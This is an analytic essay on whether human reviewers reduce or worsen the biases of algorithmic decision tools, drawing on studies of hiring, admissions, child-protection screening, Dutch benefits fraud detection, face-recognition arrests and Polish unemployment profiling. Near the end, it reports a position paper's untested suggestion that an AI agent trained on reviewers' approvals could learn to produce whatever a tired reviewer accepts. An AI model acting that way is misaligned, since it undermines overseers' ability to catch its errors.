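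Recruiters contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy. If half the pool were women, the tool alone would have selected about 9.5 women, manual search 10.3, and the two combined 10.6. Consulting the tool's list as well as searching manually would therefore add only about one woman for every three or four vacancies.

Kaya and Bogers describe the combination as more than the sum of its parts and suggest that seeing the list improved the later searches. They report a statistically significant difference of 0.063 between the combination and manual search, but 0.854 − 0.813 is 0.041. The 0.063 matches the difference in their results between manual search after review and manual search alone.

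The self-selection mentioned earlier is a more serious problem, since recruiters chose when to skip the list. Suppose recruiters always contact 8 women and 12 men for a construction job and 10 of each for an office job, whether or not they look at the list. If construction makes up half of the vacancies where they skip the list but only 40% of those where they consult it, the ratio of women to men contacted will be 0.82 when they skip it and 0.85 when they consult it. These ratios are close to the published figures, even though the list has no effect in this example.

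The study's numbers suggest that something like this happened. The tool produced a list for every vacancy, including those where nobody looked at it. The ratio for all 100 recommendations was 0.659 where recruiters consulted the list and 0.642 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where they skipped it. By the same calculation, the ratio for the top of the list was 0.71 where they consulted it and about 0.68 where they skipped it. These figures are approximate because the published ratios are monthly averages, but they imply that the two groups of vacancies already differed by 0.03 to 0.05 before any recruiter made a choice. That is about as large as the combination's advantage of 0.041, so the claim that people and AI together are fairer than people alone is weak.

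The evidence for the improvement from the tool's list to the reviewed list is stronger, because both figures can come from the same vacancies. Where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 at the top of the list to 0.791 among the recommended candidates they contacted. The reason is less clear. Kaya and Bogers credit closer scrutiny, since the ratio also rose from the candidates recruiters viewed to those they clicked on and then to those they contacted. They add that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results, which would make deliberate balancing difficult. Another possibility, which the study doesn't test, is that if the tool underrates women, only strong female candidates make its list, and recruiters looking for the best candidates then choose them more often.

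The result also has limited applicability because names were hidden from the Danish recruiters. This gave them less opportunity to apply their own stereotypes than Wilson's participants, who saw names that signalled race.

Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names for people who had not stated it. This is probably a minor problem. In tests, the method classified 94.5% of people, almost always correctly, and the overall pattern was the same when the researchers used only self-reported gender.

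Mesut Kaya, the lead author, works at Jobindex, and only he had access to the data. The company has an interest in showing that its recruiters and its tool work well together. Even so, the paper openly reports the tool's underrepresentation of women and unflattering details about the recruiters. In nursing and midwifery, where about 70% of the CVs belong to women, recruiters contacted women at only 0.87 times the rate for men. For electricians the ratio was 0.59. These figures compare people within one job category, so they come closer than the headline ratios to comparing equally qualified people. A breakdown by category of skipped and consulted vacancies would help settle the question about combining recruiters with the tool, but the paper leaves that for future work.

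### Different scores for the same university applicant

Lee and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomising the advice. A selective US university wanted a score to help admissions officers manage a large number of applications after it stopped requiring standardised tests. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, because deliberately showing officers worse scores for some applicants would have been unethical. One model was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the researchers randomly assigned which model's score the officers saw.

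The models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73% of applicants, usually by one or two points. If officers relied heavily on the score they saw, applicants who happened to get the higher one should have been admitted noticeably more often. Officers admitted about 4.4% of those applicants, compared with 4.0% of those who got the lower score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear effect among first-generation students or members of underrepresented minorities.

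Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admits so few people that an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result rules out wholesale copying of the kind Wilson found, but not a smaller influence that would matter to a rejected applicant.

The experiment also doesn't show that the admissions officers corrected anything. They may have given the score little weight, or used it but discounted small differences. Both models learned from the university's past decisions, so they could share a bias, and swapping one for the other would not reveal whether officers had passed that bias on. Every application in the experiment had a score, so the results don't show what officers would decide without one.

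### Why review helped in one place and hurt in another

A reviewer tends to reduce a tool's disparity if her own choices are more balanced than the tool's, as the recruiters' were at Jobindex. In the mid-Atlantic court, most judges' own choices had larger racial gaps than the tool's, so their overrides generally increased the disparity. It is less clear why the recruiters were more balanced than their tool and most of the judges were not.

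One plausible reason is that the bail report listed the defendant's race and gender, while Jobindex hid gender in its search results. This explanation fits the judges' survey answers and their harsher treatment of non-white defendants after a shocking case. But the court and the portal also differed in country, task, time available and type of disparity, and neither study varied what reviewers could see. A court could test the explanation by leaving race off the report for a random half of cases.

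Fear of blame may also influence these decisions. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see whether a detained one would have behaved well, so a judge who fears blame has a reason to detain. A recruiter who contacts one more woman among 23 candidates takes almost no risk. The Kentucky and election results are consistent with this explanation, but applying it to recruiters is conjecture.

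There is better evidence that the form of the advice matters. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the state added a recommendation to a rating they mostly already had. The admissions officers saw only a rough score meant to guide their attention, and it barely affected their decisions. Lee and colleagues suspect that this framing, the officers' experience and their freedom to use their own judgment all weakened the score's influence, but their experiment did not vary any of these. In the laboratory, a biased flag also influenced clinicians less than a biased instruction did.

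Private information helped only the reviewers who used it well. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Research on child-protection workers in one US county has reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The bail researchers suggest teaching judges which facts to consider and regularly telling them which released defendants went on to commit misconduct. No court in these studies tried this, and the feedback would leave out people whom judges had wrongly kept in jail.

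Choosing better reviewers might also help some workplaces more than others. The judges differed greatly, and those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, perhaps because the recruiters all used the same search engine. A court might therefore gain a lot by reassigning its weakest reviewers, while Jobindex would probably gain more by changing the tool or the search engine.

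## Child-protection screening: opposite conclusions from one county

Since August 2016, staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. They investigate a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded that staff reduce the racial disparity the tool would produce on its own. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, finding that the tool reduces the racial disparity in staff decisions.

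### How the county screens a report

1. A teacher, police officer, relative or neighbour reports a concern. If it meets the state's legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate. Most reports allege neglect instead, and for these the county can choose.
2. A call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's linked records, which cover earlier reports, arrests and contact with other public services.
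3. The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in the home, it uses those records to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest child's result, as a score from 1 to 20. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed whichever score was higher.)
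4. A score above 17 triggers a default to investigate, as long as one of the children is 16 or younger. Since late 2018, a second notice has recommended against investigating some low-scoring families with older children. For everyone else there is no default.
5. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override either default, but must document the reasons for dropping a high-scoring case.
6. If the county investigates, a caseworker who has not seen the score visits the home. In severe cases a court may then order the child's removal.

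Supervisors have real power over which cases are investigated. In the tool's first two years, about 29% of the children in neglect reports had the high-risk flag, and supervisors declined to investigate 21% of those. Which decision favours the family is less obvious than in hiring, where applicants want an interview. An investigation can bring help that the family needs, but it can also frighten them and lead to the loss of a child.

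### Compared with the tool alone

The county has never let the tool decide by itself, so Cheng and colleagues had to simulate that. They took about 48,000 screening decisions on individual children from August 2016 to May 2018 and assumed that the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more and no others. They chose 15 because the tool's display labels scores of 15 or more as high risk, and because the rule would have led to investigations of 62% of children, close to the actual 58%.

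Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. Most of the narrowing came from staff investigating about 2,400 fewer Black children than the rule would have. They also investigated about 400 more white children. The rule would have produced a larger gap than the staff did at every cutoff from 10 to 20, although the gap at 15 is the second largest in that range.

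To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff said they weighed the score against everything else in the report because the score took too little account of the allegation itself. In one case the researchers watched, a family scored 20 because of a long history with public services, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Staff also thought the tool overrated families who depend on public services, since visits to a private therapist don't appear in county records. If Black families use public services more, discounting such scores would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. Five screeners also said they considered race to allow for biased reporting.

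These explanations are plausible but unproven. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions, when a newer version of the tool was in use, and the researchers showed staff the figures on disparities before asking about fairness.

The simulated rule would also have been more accurate than the staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%, when accuracy is measured by later removals and repeat reports. This measure favors the tool, which was trained to predict those outcomes, while staff said they were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now. The measure is also unreliable where the rule and the staff disagreed, because investigating a family changes what happens to it next.

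### Compared with staff before the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared the racial gap before and after the tool arrived:

effect = (Black rate − white rate) after − (Black rate − white rate) before.

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points, or 31%, smaller. The investigation rate for Black children fell by about 4 points, while the rate for white children barely changed. Among reports with similar allegations, family details and risk scores, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

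Attributing this fall to the tool assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Pennsylvania had widened its definition of child abuse at the end of 2014, and the opioid crisis was affecting mainly white communities, so the researchers adjusted for the type of allegation and for drug or alcohol concerns. Their year-by-year results show a sharp drop in 2016, followed by a partial rebound. The drop lasted among reports scoring above 17, where the gap shrank by 6.0 of its 9.2 points. The default covers most of those reports, which is good evidence that it contributed to the drop.

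For removals, the researchers had a better comparison. The county investigates every abuse report whatever its score, so any change in the gap between Black and white children's removals after abuse reports must have a cause other than the score, and that gap hardly changed. After neglect reports, the gap in removals within three months had been about 3.5 points. It fell by 1.7 points more than the gap for abuse reports, a reduction of 48%. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.5 points to no change, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. In the raw figures from 2015 onwards, removals after neglect reports fell by about 1.4 points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for white children.

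Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. Allegheny County contracted them to build the tool, they still work with the county on other projects, and they disclose interests in a data consulting company. An independent evaluation for the county, published in 2019, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, but found that the racial gap in accuracy may have grown.

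### How both findings can be true

A third team got a different result for the period before the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool neither widened nor narrowed the racial gap. A fuller version under the same title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also simulated the tool alone, keeping the number of investigations constant and using the scores staff had seen at the time. The table gives all three teams' figures for the Black-white gap in investigations, in percentage points.

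| Study | Staff before the tool | Tool alone (simulated) | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 20 | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | – | 7.6 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies cover different years, and Cheng's team counted children while the others counted reports. Within the first row, though, the staff with the tool had a smaller gap than either the tool alone or the staff alone. Cheng's team and Rittenhouse's team can both be right because they compared the same arrangement with different baselines.

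The claim that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap is better supported than the claim that it improved on the old decisions. Both teams that simulated the tool alone found a clearly larger gap, and Cheng's result held at every cutoff. The second claim depends on what would have happened without the tool. Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can credit the tool with the fall from 11.3 to 9, because the county changed other practices at around the same time. Rittenhouse's team has many more years of data and a pattern that fits the default, so their explanation is probably at least partly right. However, Fogliato's team found no change over the shorter period from 2015 to 2017.

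An invented example shows how staff and the tool together could produce more even results than either alone. Suppose the tool gives high scores to 60 of every 100 reported Black families and 40 of every 100 reported white families.

- A tool that investigated all the high scorers and nobody else would produce a gap of 20 points.
- Before the tool, staff investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families, 60% of high-scoring white families and 30% of everyone else. That makes 42 + 12 = 54 Black families and 24 + 18 = 42 white families, a gap of 12 points.
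- With the default, staff investigate 75% of all high scorers and still 30% of everyone else. That makes 45 + 12 = 57 and 30 + 18 = 48, a gap of 9 points.

The default makes staff treat families with the same score alike. Staff also use other information, so the score does not decide every case. The remaining 9 points come entirely from the difference in scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county designed the tool to inform staff, not replace them. This is a good objection for a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, because the alternative is its present staff. But a county that already has the tool must decide how binding to make it, and the simulation indicates what might happen if overrides became rarer. Some critics fear that a county short of money might one day let the tool decide. Haim and Vaithianathan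 (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, suggest a smaller step in that direction, in which agencies could presume an investigation for every high score unless the screening team gives reasons against it.

The two teams' real disagreement is about that kind of default. Cheng and colleagues urge caution about it because it may discourage staff from disagreeing with the tool when they should. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it produced much of the improvement. Both could be right about this too, since a default at 18 that supervisors override a fifth of the time could well help even if a stricter one at 15 did harm.

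### When the tool displayed wrong scores

For at least the first 17 months, a software fault made some database queries return zeros for parts of a family's record. The tool then displayed the wrong score, usually one that was too low, though most errors were small. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the database. No ethics board would let researchers show staff false scores for real children, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see whether reviewers notice a tool's mistakes.

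Staff investigated families more often when the tool showed a wrongly low score than when it correctly showed an equally high risk. If they had copied the tool, they would have investigated the families with wrongly low scores less often. Investigations of these families also led to services more often, which suggests that staff had recognised a real need. Reports that should have carried the high-risk flag led to investigations at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

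However, the fault did not affect families at random. Those whose scores came out too low may have been in more serious trouble than others with the same true score, which would make staff look more vigilant than they were. There is also a hint of automation bias when the error went the other way. In 41 reports the high-risk flag appeared by mistake, and staff investigated these more often than similar reports without it, although the investigations led to services less often. With so few reports, this could be chance. Automation bias would make sense here, though, because a screener who distrusts a low score can recommend an investigation, while one who distrusts a flag needs a supervisor's approval.

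Fogliato and colleagues found that staff responded to the score in much the same way for Black and white children. The racial gap in staff decisions was smaller than the tool's own because staff used other information about each case, not because they overrode the tool more readily for one group.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that screeners hired after the tool arrived followed the score more closely than those who had worked without it, but compensated for the fault about as well. They also found that the racial gap among reports with the same displayed score disappeared after they accounted for case details and for the fault, which had affected Black and white families unequally.

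### Evidence from other counties

The strongest evidence on child-protection screening is a randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random set of families they could also consult a score from 1 to 20. Vaithianathan and colleagues also built this tool, which had no default. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

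Grimon and Mills judged decisions by hospital records, whereas most studies in this field judge them by what the agency does next. Among the 4,681 cases in the trial, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it freed them from searching through old records and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family since, information unavailable to the tool. Most judges in the bail study used this kind of private information badly.

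The results on race are encouraging but uncertain. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or roughly 190 cases. Differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

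Grimon and Mills could not test a group in which the tool decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they simulated one, as Cheng's team had. They estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have alone, both in protecting children and in avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. Because the trial also found that the score helped the staff, it supports both sides of the Allegheny dispute.

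Haim and Vaithianathan studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limit allowed the score to appear only in morning meetings. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of them to a less intrusive assessment. There was no change for high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even as use of the tool grew. The paper does not report effects by race.

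This evidence is weaker than near-random access suggests. Morning teams sent 48% of children on for a formal investigation or the less intrusive assessment, and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. Something besides the score could have caused that difference. Comparing mornings with afternoons before the tool arrived in December 2021 would help check this, but the researchers could not reliably separate morning from afternoon decisions in the earlier data. If the small effects are real, they fit the findings from Allegheny County and from Kentucky's courts, where a recommendation or default seems to have changed decisions more than a score alone.

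### Whether the investigations are warranted

Equal investigation rates would not show that the county investigates the right families. If one family in ten needs an investigation and staff investigate six in ten from each group, the gap is zero but most of the investigations are unnecessary. A county could also close its gap by investigating more white families without investigating fewer Black families. And if children in one group face more danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected.

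Rittenhouse and colleagues address this by estimating the *unwarranted* disparity, the gap between Black and white children who face the same risk of future maltreatment. It fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. Staff also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that staff dismissed but that ended in a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

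These estimates treat removal as a sign of maltreatment, which critics dispute. One Allegheny screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal by definition. Others said that some children enter care because of family conflict, without abuse or neglect. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children too readily, a tool that predicts removals will score those children too high, and checking decisions against removals will make the high scores look justified. Using hospital records instead, as in Colorado, avoids most of this problem.

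A screening tool also cannot change who gets reported. Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Even if staff investigated the same share of reports for each group, investigations would be about six times as common per capita among Black residents as among other residents. That difference may partly reflect poverty and real danger, and partly closer surveillance. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which call screeners accounted for at most 19% of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care.

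Some critics reject comparing rates at all. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites researchers who argue that the child welfare system endangers families through constant surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools like Allegheny's build those practices in. It also cites an argument that developers' design choices are policy choices made outside democratic control. Choosing to predict removals and making investigation the default above a score of 17 are both examples.

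## Case reports of human review that checked little

Supervisors in Allegheny County could read a family's full record and regularly overrode the tool's high-risk flag. Regulators, lawyers and researchers have described other reviewers, including Dutch benefits officials, US detectives and Polish job-centre clerks, who had less information, less freedom or less reason to disagree. These three cases are not equally well documented, and the evidence of bias against a group is clearest in the Dutch case.

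### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for incorrect claims for childcare benefit. According to a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and nursery. It scored each application from 0 to 1, and each month officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

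The officials looked through the details the parent had entered and could ask for documents by phone, by letter or in person. The tax authority confirmed in writing that they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Because nationality affects the right to benefits, officials could see the parent's nationality and might guess that it was why they had received the file, but they could not check whether this was true.

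One indicator in the risk score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the benefits office told investigators that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the estimated risk, though never enough on its own to produce a high score. The data protection authority confirmed that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the practice went back to 2013. The office removed the indicator because it no longer improved the predictions. The law requires most foreign parents to have a right of residence, but the model had no indicator for that.

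Officials could in principle correct the model by approving a claim it had flagged. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, which gave it a reason to find fault with claims. A missing signature was enough for it to reclaim everything a family had received.

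With rules that strict, a model's disparity can remain after review even if officials treat every file alike. Suppose 30% of Dutch families and 30% of immigrant families have made a small mistake, and the model selects 1% of the Dutch families and 5% of the immigrant families for review. Officials who find every mistake will penalise 0.3% of the Dutch families and 1.5% of the immigrant families, which is the same five-to-one ratio.

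It is unclear how long officials spent on each file or how often they cleared one. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer. If a family labelled as fraudulent had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. Families with that record could not pay in instalments.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the wider scandal, which had driven some families into bankruptcy and brought down the Dutch cabinet that January. The model probably did not cause most of this harm, since 100 files a month is only 1,200 a year. In a companion document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

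Figures published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, put the odds ratio for selection by the risk model in 2018 at 5.74 for recipients of foreign descent compared with other recipients. If the model selected 1% of other recipients, it would have selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent. The citizenship indicator can't account for all of this difference, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. The ratio doesn't show how many of the selected applications were incorrect.

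The officials' own choices seem to have been even more unequal. Amnesty reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. One team that pursued organised fraud chose its cases without the model, though it sometimes looked up the scores. The odds ratio for its investigations in 2014 was 16.10, compared with 8.39 for the model. The two ratios cover different kinds of investigation, so they don't prove that the model was fairer than officials would have been at the same task. But they make it doubtful that more thorough review by the same officials would have removed the bias.

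### Face recognition by US police

Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the people who look most similar. Police policies often treat a match only as a lead, which officers must corroborate before arresting anyone. By April 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of these people. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15. That is a minimum, because the AI Incident Database names a man, Jason Vernau, who is not on the April list.

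One of the 14 is Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. Detectives in one county learned that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. In two other counties, the investigator told detectives only that someone had recognised the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect elsewhere. The detectives compared the pictures, thought they looked alike and did not check where she had been at the time.

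Comparing the pictures was a weak check because the software selects people who resemble the culprit, so even a false match tends to look right. Line-ups have the same problem. A witness who guesses blindly among six photos has a one-in-six chance of picking an innocent suspect. But if software chose him because he looks like the culprit, and the other five people don't, even a careful witness will probably pick him. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

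Some officers also had evidence against the match. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024, though he lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. According to his lawsuit, police knew that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" and that number-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby, but they did not tell the court. If the lawsuit is right, this looks like the automation bias studied in experiments. In another case, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*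 (2026).

A judge who signs an arrest warrant is also a reviewer, but can check only what the police disclose. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a false face recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ACLU had recorded no wrongful arrests in Kentucky by June, so Osorio's case probably adds to the 15.

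Most of the known victims are Black. That could be because the software produces more false matches for Black people, because police run more searches on them, or because officers check those matches less carefully. A list of victims isn't enough to separate these causes. Tests have repeatedly found higher false-match rates for people of colour, although Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences. If officers catch few false matches in any group, the software's disparity will carry over to arrests, even if the officers are impartial. Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are both white, so the poor checking is not confined to Black suspects.

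### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2020), in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, studied a program that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019. Clerks used it to interview each unemployed person and chose from fixed lists of answers. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22. The program then assigned the person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people got profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III.

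A clerk talking to someone face to face could easily learn something that the 22 answers didn't cover. But Niklas reports that the rules made it difficult to change a profile, and that the system confused many clerks. It is unclear how often they changed one. Even a very low rate would not prove that the clerks trusted the program, because they may have influenced the result earlier by choosing the answers.

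Good evidence of this kind of hidden override comes from the United States. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, mostly in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate a defendant's risk score and can override the resulting recommendation if they justify it to the court in writing. Many interviewees said they also intervened in ways that changed the score's inputs or outputs. One officer, for instance, counted 20 hours of work a week as employment whether or not the defendant paid tax on it. An auditor who counted only written overrides would miss these choices and any bias in them.

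In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that the Polish program shut many unemployed people out of support and left them no right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and called for such a right. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* reports that the group also argued that the criteria, which included disability and place of residence, were discriminatory. This is a reasonable objection to the program's inputs, but it does not establish a disparity in the results, which would require comparing the help that disabled and non-disabled people with similar needs received.

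### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests doesn't show how often officers catch false matches, because a detective who correctly rejects one causes no lawsuit or inquiry. Fifteen wrongful arrests could result from officers acting on 1% of about 1,500 false matches or 90% of about 17. Officers would have caught nearly all the false matches in the first case and only two in the second.

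Many failures also stay hidden. Nearly five years passed between Kimberlee Williams's arrest and the ACLU's letters to Maryland police about it. Case reports are therefore good evidence of how review can fail, but they can't show how often it does.

### Why reviewers let recommendations stand

The simplest cause is that reviewers lacked information. Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a file, and detectives in two Maryland counties did not even know that software was involved. Giving reviewers the reasons would help, but probably not enough, since explanations misled people in several of the experiments described earlier.

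Workload is harder to establish as a cause in these three cases. The clearest sign of it is the Dutch €3,000 threshold, which the tax authority used solely to process thousands of instalment-plan requests faster. A heavy workload weakens review more if reviewers have to justify only their overrides, as in Virginia and, for high-scoring cases, Allegheny County.

Suppose an official has eight hours to review 80 files. Approving the tool's recommendation takes five minutes, and overriding it takes an extra 15 because she has to write a justification. Checking all 80 files takes 400 minutes, which leaves time for only five overrides. If the tool is wrong on 16 files, she can correct at most 31% of its errors, even if she notices every one. She will presumably choose the errors that are easiest to explain, which may not be spread evenly across groups.

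An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including approvals. But making overrides easier doesn't always improve decisions. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the tool when they overrode it, so a court like theirs might benefit from requiring more paperwork for overrides.

Fear of blame probably matters too, for the same reason as in bail decisions. If an official clears a fraudulent claim, her managers may later find out, but if she wrongly stops an honest one, the harm falls mainly on the family. Following the recommendation also gives her an excuse, much as it seems to have done for Kentucky's judges.

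### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which people blame the human closest to an automated system, although that person had little control over what it did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her idea supports Green's objection that oversight policies shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

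The three cases only partly fit the idea of a crumple zone. A Dutch official who rubber-stamped a flag without knowing the reason for it would have had little real control, but it was the cabinet that resigned. The detective in Osorio's case faces a personal lawsuit, but he could have looked for other evidence, and the complaint says his department's policy required more than a match. Under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, he had enough power and probably enough knowledge to bear some responsibility. Suing only the detective would still leave out whoever bought the software and trained officers to use it. Dillon's lawsuit names three agencies as well as individual officers, which is one way to avoid a crumple zone.

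### Losing the skill to review

Even a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time may get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are writing about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces more plans, actions and requests for approval than a person can examine, so she starts approving them out of habit.
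2. She does less of the underlying work herself and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot a mistake.
3. She relies on shortcuts, such as trusting output that is fluent or cites sources.
4. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, it may learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer will accept.

The second step draws on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the better an automated system becomes, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues raise the last step as a possibility but did not observe it. A simpler version could have affected the Dutch model, which learned from applications classified as incorrect. An official's unfair decision might have raised the scores of similar families later.

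This is a position paper. Much of its evidence comes from programming, writing and older kinds of automation, and none of it measures a disparity. There is also some evidence against a rapid loss of skill from Allegheny County, where screeners who had never worked without the tool compensated for its wrong scores about as well as their longer-serving colleagues. That result may not apply to agents, because checking one score against a family's records is much easier than following an agent through dozens of steps.

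Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for the person to approve, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also think better explanations and logs would not be enough, because a tired reviewer won't read them. They recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks and rewards for careful checking. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view first, though this did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

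Their most useful proposal for detecting bias is to plant known errors in the system's output and see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could plant the same errors in files from two groups and compare the catch rates, which would measure d directly for each group. Ordinary monitoring can't do this because a falling override rate, for instance, could mean either that the reviewer has stopped paying attention or that the tool has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use such monitoring to police their staff.

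### The people around the reviewer

Most of these remedies concern one reviewer and one system. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. In her view, professional knowledge comes partly from working with others, so a reviewer can't just carry it into any workplace. A confident risk score may discourage a reviewer from asking a colleague for a second opinion and learning from it. Developers need to study how professionals work as well as ask a few experts for advice.

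Banks offers a theory without testing it, but some of the evidence fits it. In the Colorado trial, the social workers who made good use of a score worked in teams. Contact with the people affected could also have prevented some of the errors in the Dutch and American cases. Dutch parents could have supplied a missing document if someone had told them which one it was, and Dillon told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.

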